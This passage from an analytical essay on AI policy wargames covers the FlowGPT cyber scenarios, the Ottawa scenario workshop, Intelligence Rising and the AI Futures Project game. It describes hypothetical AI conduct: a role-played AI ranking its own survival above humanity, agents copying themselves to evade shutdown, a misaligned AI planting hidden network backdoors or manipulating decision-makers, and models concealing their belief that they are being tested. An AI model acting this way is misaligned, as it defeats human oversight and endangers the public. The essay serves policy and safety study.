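Researchers can sometimes check for this by looking inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made from two language models. One turns a model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state, into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool picked up cases in which the model "believed, but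 did not say" that it was in a test.

The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A description could help with the reconstruction and still mislead a person, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. An official who read "the model believes this is a test" should treat it as a good lead that needs confirmation.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, because models' written reasoning may reveal less and less. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of misbehaviour often depend on working out what a model was "thinking"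 (Lindsey's quotation marks) or what in its circumstances led it to act. His team at Anthropic has therefore moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that should help with safety within 18 months.

Such tools require access to the model, however. Some players in Robot Insurgency rightly wanted to capture copies of the agents and analyse them, but the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe has to be trained, starting from copies of the model it explains. The researchers have released trained versions for some popular open-weight models. For any other model, investigators would need to obtain the weights and train a new version, and they would also need records of what the agents were reading and writing when they attacked.

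## Can the AI, or the company that makes it, be controlled?

When somebody at the railway exercise asks whether anyone can stop the timetabling agent, an engineer will take the question to mean whether the agent will obey a stop command and stay stopped. A government lawyer will take it to mean whether the ministry can force the company that built the agent to send that command, and whether anyone else has a copy of the agent.

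The engineer is asking whether the agent can be controlled, while the lawyer is asking whether a government can control the developer and copies of the model. A country can have either kind of control without the other. A model that does exactly what its users want is dangerous if the users are criminals and the government cannot control the company. A government that owns the company outright may still have an agent that follows no one's instructions.

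Disputes often mix control of the AI with control of the company because the two failures look alike to a minister, who gives an order and sees the machines keep running. The shutdown disputes in Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency involved both, since players needed a way to stop the machines and the help of the companies that operated them. But the two problems need different remedies. Research on making models obey does nothing about a company that refuses to cooperate. A licensing law could address that, but not a model that its own developer can't stop.

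### The FlowGPT exercises

The German, Dutch and French officials in Shamir and colleagues' three exercises faced an almost entirely legal problem. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model that is among the most capable in existence, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer. The harm comes from how these customers use the model, which hasn't escaped anyone's control.

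This premise would have seemed less plausible a year earlier. A previous RAND study had given people AI help with offensive cyber tasks and found no statistically significant benefit, and the participants almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

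The officials first had to decide whether they were in a crisis. They debated what pace and scale of attacks would amount to a national emergency rather than a routine problem for the police and the cybersecurity agency, and this used up time they could have spent responding. They came away wanting the government to agree on thresholds in advance.

A threshold can hide a disagreement about AI, though. Suppose a country normally suffers 50 serious attacks a week and has just had 100. One minister thinks a shortage of skilled criminals will keep the number near 100. Another thinks AI agents now do the skilled work, so the number will double every week. If emergency measures take three weeks to start working, a threshold of 400 attacks a week looks prudent to the first minister. The second would expect to cross it in two weeks and face 3,200 attacks a week by the time the measures worked. Sperisen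 and colleagues' findings support the second minister's view that skill is less of a limit than it was. They don't establish that attacks will double every week, because criminals still need ways to choose victims and collect money.

### Acting against a national champion

FlowGPT's developer was a national champion, a company that a government supports as a strategic asset. To act against it, the cabinet had to admit a failure of governance and accept the political and economic consequences of acting against a company it had funded.

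A player may hesitate to restrict FlowGPT because she thinks the criminals would switch to another model. A facilitator could check whether this is her reason by asking if she would restrict it were there no substitute.

A similar argument has taken place outside an exercise. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, reported that more than thirty professionals had signed a letter to the US administration that cited international competition and the need to patch weaknesses in networks. A minister defending FlowGPT could use both arguments almost unchanged. The second is more awkward for a government, because restricting a model may also weaken the people defending against it.

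The scenario gives its European players an AI champion they can discipline, which is a fairly optimistic assumption. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that the EU needs to reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models. If FlowGPT belonged to a company in California, a cabinet in The Hague could not threaten to withdraw the company's funding. It could ask Washington for help or try to cut off its own citizens' access, but neither would do much about criminals in a third country.

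Players saw public funding and procurement as ways to get more information from developers. Some evidence from the United States, where the government is a big customer, supports this. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that technology companies were proposing safety measures to keep getting federal contracts. But the measures were secret, and lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Buying power may persuade a company to talk to officials without giving anyone else a way to check what they agreed.

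### Taking the developer's word

The cabinet had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks itself, so it depended on assessments that the developer volunteered and might have slanted. The developer had a reason to play down what FlowGPT was doing. In the Two Moonshots exercise, which Predd and colleagues ran, the American company instead had a reason to exaggerate what its system could do.

How much a developer's report that its safeguards work should change a minister's mind depends on how likely she thinks the developer would be to say so if they had failed. Suppose she thinks FlowGPT's safeguards are as likely to have failed as to be working, and the developer would certainly report that they work if they did. If she thinks it would also report this 80% of the time when they had failed, the report should lower her estimate of the chance of failure only from 50% to about 44% (0.4 divided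 by 0.9). A colleague who also starts at 50% but thinks the developer would hide a failure 10% of the time should drop to about 9% (0.05 divided by 0.55).

These two ministers have read the same document and started from the same estimate. They now disagree sharply about whether FlowGPT is safe because they disagree about how honest the company is. A briefing on how the safeguards work might not narrow that disagreement. The players proposed independent technical capacity to evaluate AI, which would help both ministers as long as the testers were good enough to notice a failure.

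### Whom to warn

The officials also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted countries or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Wide sharing makes sense to someone who sees criminals with a powerful model as a common enemy, but someone who expects an adversary to study the warnings for signs of weakness would share them only with allies. A government could compromise by describing the attackers' methods without identifying which of its own systems they had breached, but even this reveals something about what it can detect.

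Players needed international cooperation because the model and the attacks crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow to be useful during the crisis. They wanted multilateral arrangements that governments could activate quickly. Domestically, they found specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

### What the open-weight turn removes

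In the second turn, a competitor appears with the same capabilities as FlowGPT and few safety constraints, and its weights are open. Shamir and colleagues write that this eliminates the leverage the government had in the first turn. It does so by removing the assumptions behind most of the obvious responses:

| Response | What it assumes | After the open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Have the developer close criminals' accounts | Criminals reach the model through the developer | They can run their own copies |
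| Require better safeguards | Users can't remove them | Users can alter the model |
| Demand records of misuse | The developer can see what users do | It can't see what happens on other people's machines |
| Threaten to withdraw funding | A developer that gives in can solve the problem | It can't recall the copies |
| Strengthen hospitals' and power companies' defences | Defenders can find and repair the weaknesses in time | Still useful, and more urgent |

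The organisers wrote the competitor into the scenario, so although the player who predicted that criminals would switch models now seems to have been right, its arrival isn't evidence that restricting a real model would fail. Her colleagues can still learn from it how much of their plan depended on there being only one company to call.

"Eliminates" may also be slightly too strong. A model as capable as FlowGPT would probably need expensive hardware, so a government could pressure the companies that rent out that hardware. Criminals could respond by using stolen or foreign machines, as the railway's agent may have done, and models that need less hardware would make this pressure even less effective. Still, a player who expects large amounts of computing power to remain scarce has reason to believe some control is left.

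The release also has one advantage for the cabinet, because officials who could not check the developer's claims about FlowGPT can download the competing model and test it themselves. Open weights make it much harder to control who uses a model but easier to find out what it can do, so a minister who worries mainly about whether companies can be trusted might mind them less than one who worries mainly about criminals.

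The remaining options are mostly defensive, and the officials found they were badly prepared for them. Their proposals ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. But national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed those systems were, so the players couldn't work out what to protect first. Such an assessment would be useful under either turn, so it is a better candidate for a no-regret action than most of the others.

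### The Ottawa workshop

The FlowGPT scenario barely addresses the engineer's question. A Canadian workshop on 26 March 2025 treated it as one of three things the future depends on. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa for the day. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, which the think tank published in 2026, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the scenarios and summarise the discussion.

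Participants in this exercise received a background paper in advance and discussed different versions of the year 2030, rather than playing through a crisis in turns. The organisers combined five rates of growth in AI capabilities, two levels of how reliably people can control the systems, and three numbers of frontier developers. This gave 30 possible futures, from which they picked five.

In the first scenario, progress stalls while people adopt the AI they already have. In the second, AI is powerful and mostly controllable but falls short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The other three involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), which vastly exceeds human abilities at most or all intellectual tasks. In one of these, several rivals have controllable ASIs. In another, a single company or country has the only controllable ASI. In the last, nobody can control the ASI.

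Comparing the ASI scenarios shows how much of the policy depends on controllability:

| | People can control ASI | Nobody can control ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | War between its owners, or tyranny by a sole owner | The AI disempowers or destroys humanity |
| Who should build it | Whoever can best resist takeover by one faction | Nobody, until there is enough evidence that people can control it |
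| Value of being first | Possibly overwhelming power | None, because the winner loses control too |
| Purpose of cooperation | To prevent war and share the benefits | To stop anyone, anywhere, from building it |
| Emergency plan | Agreed limits on sabotage and retaliation | Isolate or destroy the data centre, and shut down the internet if necessary |

Two officials who agree about how soon ASI might arrive and how bad a catastrophe would be could still want opposite things if they disagree about whether people can control it. An official who thinks people can control ASI might seriously consider helping a trusted ally build it first, while one who thinks they can't would see helping anyone build it as a mistake.

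The lawyer's question also arises in the scenarios where the AI can be controlled. In one version, five private companies each have an ASI that obeys them perfectly, but the companies themselves are not controlled, and they use their ASIs to influence governments or take them over. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore suggest bringing such companies under democratic state control before they build ASI, since it may be too late afterwards. They also doubt that control by a single government would be safe, and raise the possibility of an international body in which rival military powers keep each other in check.

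A weakness of the five scenarios is that none is devoted to AI that is well short of superintelligence but still hard to control, although the second allows for some loss of control over agents. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would fit best in such a scenario. Only the last scenario involves uncontrollable AI, partly because Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought control more feasible for less capable AI. They considered controllable superintelligence highly unlikely on short timelines, but included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

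### What the participants disagreed about

The organisers fixed controllability in advance, so the discussions show what people still disagree about once they have accepted it, but not whether participants believed in it.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about who would be in control. The group that imagined an American ASI agreed that one company's chief executive would have ultimate control, and some foresaw a struggle inside the country, from nationalisation to a military coup. The group that imagined a Chinese ASI spoke mainly about China as a country. Some called that future "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody identified a benefit. Several saw the United States as an ally whose values would reduce the danger. When somebody asked what would happen if American politics changed, some could only suggest hoping to be on America's good side.

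The two groups seem to have made different assumptions about whether a government can control an AI company, with an American company escaping its government's control and a Chinese one remaining under it. Neither assumption is certain, and the organisers' list of variants included an ASI owned by the US government and one owned by a Chinese company.

Participants also disagreed about what a controllable ASI would be good for. Some thought it might solve every problem. Others replied that many global problems persist because political will is lacking, and an ASI would not necessarily supply it. One participant in the group that discussed company-owned ASIs in effect rejected the scenario's premise, saying that the gap between human and machine abilities might eventually make human governance structures irrelevant.

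Many participants thought that even extensive planning might fail against the uncontrollable ASI, because people may be unable to imagine the risks. Some nevertheless suggested negotiating with it or finding out its motives, and in the closing session several looked for weaknesses it might have. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it would most likely be too late to stop an ASI that could outthink humanity. If they are right, nearly all the effort should go to prevention, but emergency plans are worth more if such a system would still depend for a while on power stations and human helpers. Participants also raised drastic measures, such as using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics worldwide, which they said would cause mass starvation.

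One contributor noted that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled ASI, which suggested distributing control. The FlowGPT officials worried instead about wide access, since an open-weight model is about as widely distributed as a model can be. The Canadians discussing the two less advanced scenarios shared that worry. Both concerns can be right, because distributing control protects people from a tyrant but also exposes them to criminals. A player's preference should therefore depend on whether the AI in question would help tyrants or criminals more.

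Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the resulting policies into "no regrets" actions, useful in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter most in a particular one. They argue that governments may have to start on both, because the bets could take too long to prepare once the need is obvious. Starting early makes sense for air-gapped networks (those with no outside connection) or stocks of supplies, but less so where the bets conflict. The list for a stall in progress includes removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while the list for the more advanced scenario includes joint international limits on adoption. Even the "no regrets" advice to spread reliable AI tools widely requires someone who can tell which tools are reliable.

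### Biology: the model or the people?

RAND's Viral Uplift exercise begins after a virus designed with AI has accidentally escaped and caused a pandemic. Several governments and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. In the ten runs that Shenk and colleagues report, players' advice depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on particular threat actors.

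This question is connected to the dispute over whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer". If AI mainly helps people who already have laboratories and training, the number of dangerous groups stays fairly small and intelligence agencies can try to watch them. If it lets many more people make a weapon, there will be too many to watch, and restricting the models looks better. But that requires controlling developers and copies of the models. A player could believe that AI is a game changer and still, without contradiction, give up on restricting models because the dangerous ones are already available for download.

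Players also felt a tension between security and scientific and commercial progress. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask a model the same question, so a filter will block some legitimate users and miss some dangerous ones. A service might have 100,000 users in biology, ten of whom want to build a weapon. A filter that stopped nine of the ten and wrongly blocked 1% of the others would block about 1,000 researchers. Giving verified researchers separate access would reduce the damage, though a weapons programme might have researchers with good credentials.

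Players who accept all these numbers can still disagree about whether delaying a thousand people's work is justified, which is largely a dispute about values. If one of them says that the nine will use an open-weight model instead, the dispute becomes one about controlling copies, which better filters will not resolve. The foreword to Severance, O'Prey and colleagues' (2025) report on another exercise about AI and biology warns against letting the pursuit of AI superiority become a "race to the bottom" on safety and security.

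Viral Uplift's players identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the highest-priority need. People on different sides could support this because an early warning is useful whether the virus came from a state, a terrorist or a careless laboratory, and whether or not anyone can restrict the model that helped to design it. But an early warning does not prevent the release of the virus, so agreement on surveillance does not resolve the argument about models.

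### How much human approval does cyber defence need?

The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, held in 2026, dealt with AI that the Army itself would use. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a scenario set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has escalated into a cyber war against American military networks. An adversary's AI attacks repeatedly and adapts to the defences, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. Executives from 14 technology companies each suggested how to respond, and officers and officials then questioned them.

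The Army already uses AI to detect intrusions, but it had not settled when an agent should be able to act on them without waiting for a person. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, suggested that the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, left intending to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", a scale that would set how much freedom agents get in different circumstances.

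Speed is a good argument for this. If an attack does its damage in two minutes and an officer needs ten to approve the response, the response comes too late. But the argument assumes that the agent's mistakes will stay tolerable as its workload grows. Suppose the agent wrongly disconnects a healthy system in 2% of its actions. Ten actions a day in peacetime would produce one mistake every five days, but 5,000 a day in a war would produce a hundred mistakes a day, when the Army most needs its own networks. An adversary who knew about the scale might increase its attacks to push the Army into giving its agents more freedom.

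An officer who agrees that people are too slow may still want to keep a human in the loop. She may doubt that the agent is reliable enough, or think the Army should reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as shutting down a headquarters' communications. Testing could help with doubts about reliability, and the Army plans to try some of the tools in two cyber defence units. The executives had useful experience, and many had struggled with the same questions, but companies that might sell the agents are not the ideal judges of how much supervision the agents need.

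Both sides of this argument assume that people can at least see what an agent is doing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

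## What happens when a person plays the AI, or the rules decide what it can do?

If players unplug a group of rogue agents in a game with adjudication, the facilitator might rule that the agents had already copied themselves elsewhere. A player who answers "they couldn't have" is disagreeing with the people who designed and run the game, and the other players may have no view.

Adjudicators in an ordinary wargame can settle many such questions with physics and the records of past battles. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication*, argued that this doesn't work for new kinds of conflict, such as an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, because nobody has fought one. The adjudicators, who know no more than the players, decide what could happen, which of those things does, and what to tell each team. He called them the dominant players and wanted analysts to study their moves along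 with everyone else's.

His description fits AI exercises well. Researchers can test how today's agents behave, but nobody has data on attempts to contain a superintelligence. Designers therefore have to assume how such attempts would turn out, whether they write the assumption into the scenario, make it a rule or leave the facilitator to improvise it during play. A written rule at least lets players object before it puts them at a disadvantage.

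According to *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017), the Prussians tried to create rigid rules for calculating the results of battles, but as wargaming spread after their victories in 1866 and 1870, it became more popular to let the game director judge the results. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, instead moved toward written rules.

### Intelligence Rising

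The game grew out of a free-form role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox acknowledged in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) that the role-play's results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". The designers then wrote rules, which made the games more consistent and easier to facilitate, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin works. For a researcher, the drawback is that a mistaken assumption in the rules will affect every run in the same way.

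The basic game has four teams: the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing the others' moves, and may keep some of their own secret. Each team gets two "policy actions" per turn, which it describes in its own words, such as bribing a rival's engineers or nationalising a company. The facilitator decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

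Teams also assign research capacity to a technology tree, a chart of which advances make others possible. The tree has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning. The fourth and highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. The facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged the degree of safety, and they usually required a roll even when the teams had agreed to slow down and nobody had cheated.

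If several teams finish on the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one system, 49% (0.7 × 0.7) with two, and about 34% with three. The rule therefore makes a race with several finishers more dangerous, however the players behave.

That may be realistic, but it assumes the systems fail independently. If all the companies used the same safety methods, their systems would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of a good ending would stay at 70% however many companies finished. A player who thinks safety research will spread quickly between companies has good reason to dispute the rule.

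### Forty-three games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. The organisers had forms for 17 of the games.

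A fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms for their own games as a reminder. Each facilitator then worked alone, listing answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines and behaviour. Afterwards, the three facilitators sorted their answers into clusters on a virtual board and discussed what to call the clusters.

This is a sensible way to pool memories, and working alone first should have kept one facilitator from setting the agenda. But the three facilitators had also designed the game and had been swapping lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. The study also uses "often" or "usually" where the number of games would be more informative.

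Players arrived with a wide range of views about how AI would progress and generally had some confidence in them. The facilitators had the impression that playing made people less certain and could change their beliefs a great deal. This conflicts with Downes-Martin's method, which relies on beliefs being hard to change. If a game can change them, a player's final beliefs may partly reflect the facilitator's rulings.

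The best-known pattern in the study is the gap between what companies said about safety and what they did. Company teams spent a lot of time persuading governments, including the rival government, that AI safety mattered, but they put most of their research capacity into making AI more capable and turned to safety near the end, if at all. In one example, Microsoft's team signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research was complete, then kept advancing them in secret.

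In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option to wait. No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although many players knew about the dangers. Some teams did pause development before they had a finished system.

A player acting as a company's chief executive may have deployed an AI that worried her because she thought the real chief executive would, because she liked her odds, or because she cared less about them when nobody dies in a game. Her choice therefore doesn't show that people who worry about AI will deploy it anyway. A facilitator could ask her before the roll how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, and whether she would deploy at those odds in her own company.

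Players also argued with the design, often resisting the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this resistance under common misconceptions, but allow that the players may have been judging markets realistically. They also suggest that people find extreme scenarios hard to imagine, and cite the East India Company as a precedent. The disagreement seems to be about whether governments would let a company grow that powerful, and neither the players' doubts nor the precedent settles it.

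Several of the study's conclusions combine something the designers supplied with something the players chose:

| Conclusion | What the rules or rulings supplied | What the players chose |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind companies | Companies race ahead unless governments act early | Some government players worried about misinformation while companies pursued transformative AI |
| China nationalises companies more easily | The American team faced extra checks, standing for Congress or the courts | The Chinese government and company teams planned together without any instruction to do so |
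| Agreements to slow down break easily | The facilitator secretly asked each party whether it wanted to defect | Usually at least one did |
| Companies neglect safety | The game implicitly rewarded winning at others' expense | No team waited when the facilitator offered the option |

The first conclusion is the weakest as evidence, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game to work that way. The third is stronger, but the facilitator's question may have prompted some players to think of defecting.

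All these games took place before today's systems existed. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected, partly so that world politics would still look familiar when transformative AI arrived. Avin and colleagues told players about this assumption in every debrief, and it turned out to be more accurate than their own estimates. In 2020, a player could reasonably object that the game moved too fast, but a player who said so now would have to reconcile that objection with the acceleration that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported. The early turns are also dated, because before ChatGPT players usually started by worrying about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms.

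### A person as the AI

The exercise that the AI Futures Project offers to outside groups fixes the pace of AI progress in advance and has a player act as the AI. Steven Adler describes playing that role for an afternoon in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The dozen or so players included a US president, his chief of staff and one man who represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. AI became more capable at the pace of *AI 2027*, the organisation's forecast, in which AI systems help to build their successors and surpass humans by the end of 2027.

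Adler rolled dice to determine what his character, an AI, valued. The AI was not evil, but if it had to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

Rolling dice for the AI's values avoids what could be a long argument about whether AI will share human values. But somebody still has to decide which values are possible and how likely each one is. The organisers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so a bad roll has to be possible. A player who thinks the problem is nearly solved would want different odds. Adler was following an instruction when his character protected itself, so its behaviour is no evidence that a real AI would do the same. The useful evidence is how the other players responded, including whether they noticed and what they were willing to give up to stop it.

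### A cautious America or a cautious China

One participant has compared two versions of this exercise. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the designers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the cautious and competent power. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

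The participant attributed this to leverage, since the United States had more computing power and influence abroad. If talks failed, it could go back to winning the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover, so China had reason to take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China couldn't even get Brazil to back its counterproposal when the United States was the cautious side. When China was the cautious side, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk.

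One of the organisers thought China could have done better by pushing for a deal early and more boldly. The participant pointed out that the scenario begins only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves China little time to act. The result came partly from the players' choices for China if the organiser is right, and from the starting date if lack of time was the main problem.

The two games don't show which of these explanations is right. The designers chose the distribution of computing power, the starting date and the attitude of the American side. The AI player also drew new goals for each game, so the AIs may have been easier to coexist with in one than in the other. A fairer comparison would keep the AI's goals the same and start some games nine months before superintelligence and others two years before. If a cautious China still failed with two years to negotiate,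 the case for the leverage explanation would be much stronger.

The participant also wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the second game, which gained influence by advising everyone who mattered and used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. That is an objection to the game's assumptions, and researchers could study it without a game by measuring how often a model's advice changes people's decisions.

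A reader of the comparison also complained that a handful of AI factions was far too few. He expected a future with thousands or millions of AIs pursuing different goals, because operators give each copy its own instructions. An organiser answered that the game had tried to include many AIs, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The copies in one company's data centres all had essentially the same instructions, and at one point they made up slightly more than half of the world's AIs. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people.

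This exchange is more informative than most after-action reports because each side gave a reason. Both sides agree that a model's instructions can shape its goals. They disagree about how much the smaller factions would matter, which depends on who owns the computers and whether copies with the same instructions would work together.

### Smarter than the person playing it

Adler remarked, "I'm not actually a superintelligence," and his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. So if the AI loses, the player may have missed a plan that a more capable mind would have found. But if the AI wins with a plan that a person could think of, a better planner with the same powers should be able to win too.

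But the second inference holds only if the rulings were fair to the humans. A facilitator who knows that the AI player isn't as clever as a superintelligence has a reason to be generous, and might allow a doubtful plan on the grounds that a superintelligence would have come up with a better one. The AI's victory then depends on what the facilitator believes about superintelligence.

Players' own assumptions about what an AI can do can also decide a game. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a game in which an AI openly went rogue and the players shut it down around the world by unplugging every server. That took a few months, by which time a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everybody, perhaps by a method "we'd never even think of", and they counted the game as lost.

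They may have been right. But nobody played out the AI's return, and the same argument could turn almost any human victory into a defeat. A sceptic could ask how many copies of such a system a few computers can run, how quickly it could get more computers, and whether anyone would notice. These questions can be answered without imagining a superhuman plan.

A discussion of the *AI 2027* forecast shows that players' failure to make a move proves little about whether a real AI would make it. In one of the forecast's endings, people restrain a misaligned AI called Agent-4. A reader objected that Agent-4 would have protected itself first by leaving a hidden way back into the company's network, letting a competitor steal a copy of it, or influencing the people deciding its fate. One of the forecasters replied that none of this had happened in their wargames, but that the players may have lacked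 imagination. He thought some of these plans were risky for the AI, but called the objection the best they had received so far.

Having more people play the AI should help. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* introduces a role-playing game in which all the players together act as one misaligned AI, and the game master controls the humans who oppose it. A commenter on another AI game suggested having an online crowd play the AI, because a large group could do much more in a turn than the human teams. A crowd will think of more plans than Adler could alone, but each plan still has to be one that someone in the crowd is able to think of.

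A language model could also play the AI. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a platform where models already play in wargames. A current model has more knowledge of computer security than most officials, and it can work through many options during a 30-minute round. But a model trained to be helpful might hold back when playing a rogue AI. It might also detect that the scenario is a game, as models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

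Players sometimes disagree about what the AI player represents. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who had just taken part in a test of The Endgame, describes about 40 players divided into teams, with three people playing "The AI". Some players couldn't tell whether this team was a superintelligence or people misusing powerful models. The difference affects how to oppose the team, since a threat of arrest may work on people but not on a superintelligence.

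The designer proposed to remove the confusion by having other players handle human misuse of AI. The AI team would mostly watch at first, then gain abilities as companies released better models, until it became virtually unstoppable. This would make the game much clearer. But it would also build in the assumption that people lose control of AI gradually and then suddenly, so players could no longer learn from the game whether that is true.

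### Ruling in a hurry

A facilitator may have a few minutes to decide whether China can secretly copy Alphabet's research, what Congress would do about it and how the stock market would react. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that ruling in real time can be hard because the subject covers speculative AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers, and players can try anything. Rulings are least reliable for the most inventive moves, because no rule covers them and the facilitator has probably never thought about them.

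One player in the AI Futures Project's exercise wished he could trust the game to respond accurately to people's creative strategies. He felt that its responses depended instead on quick decisions by a game master who was short of time. He thought he had learned about as much from a different, 90-minute game as from this one, which took more than six hours.

In The Endgame, players didn't know what the game master would allow, such as whether a team could build chip factories in Texas and do something else on the same turn. D. Scott Phoenix, who designed the game, had kept the rules light so he could teach them quickly. The designer who played in the test wanted to limit moves by giving teams fixed amounts of chips, computing power, talent and money. That would prevent some arguments about what a team has the resources to do, but someone would still have to decide how much computing power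 it takes to train a dangerous model.

Contrary Research has a game inspired by *AI 2027* in which a language model makes the rulings. Results depend on how the model rates each team's strategy, although the game's description promises "no dice", "no luck" and results that depend on the strategy's quality. Players may find it harder to question a model's assumptions than a facilitator's. One advantage for research is that organisers can give a model the same moves a hundred times, with the facts worded differently, and see how often it makes the same ruling.

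### Keeping a record of disputed rulings

Avin and colleagues already ask players in the debrief to write down any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. This is useful, but by then the players know how the game ended. Players could write down the odds of an action succeeding before the ruling, as in a matrix game, and the facilitator should do the same. Downes-Martin describes a classified nuclear game in 2009 whose organisers compared the effects players intended with what their opponents did next. He suggested collecting the same information from the adjudicators.

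Suppose the organisers of the railway exercise turned it into a game. A log entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Move | Engineers cut off the rented server |
| Player's forecast | 80% chance that the agent stops |
| Facilitator's forecast | 30% |
| Ruling | The agent carries on from a second server |
| Facilitator's reason | An agent that rented one server would have rented a spare |
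| Player's objection | It rented the server to finish the timetable, so it had no reason to want a spare |
| Disputed statement | "An agent will prepare for a shutdown before anyone attempts one" |

Organisers could describe the move to five other facilitators, without telling them the ruling, and ask how likely it was to succeed. If their estimates ranged from 10% to 90%, the result of the game would have depended largely on who was running it. Close agreement with the ruling would suggest that it was typical, though the facilitators could all be wrong in the same way.

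A second group could then continue from the same point with the opposite ruling. If both groups still recommended halting all freight, the dispute would not have mattered much to the decision. If only the first group did, the disputed statement would be worth testing on real agents. Researchers could give an agent a long task and the means to rent extra servers, and see whether it rents a spare before anyone interferes. The organisers could then use the result to set the odds for the next game.

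## Which disputes come from the exercise and not from what players believe?

A dispute is an artefact if it comes from the exercise and not from what players believe. A player's objection to a facilitator's ruling is plainly an artefact. Other disputes are harder to classify. The transport minister in the railway exercise may defend the trains because she thinks the agent is harmless, or because she was assigned the transport role. Agreement can also be an artefact, if players differ but something about the exercise keeps them from showing it.

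A false dispute can lead researchers to test a claim that no player really doubted, and a false agreement can leave a shaky assumption unexamined. Either can have many causes. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), which came out of discussions between that research organisation and the US Naval War College, divides a wargame into ten elements, including the scenario, the participants and the audience, any of which can fail.

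### Who gets invited

Recruitment mostly hides disputes, because people from the same social circle tend to share assumptions. In 38 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, an existing group, such as a think tank or university course, arranged for its own members to play. The other five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is strongly interested in AI risk. New groups heard about the game by word of mouth. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

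These players know the subject, so their moves should be more realistic. But there may have been no dispute in these exercises over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, while a group of trade officials could easily disagree about that among themselves.

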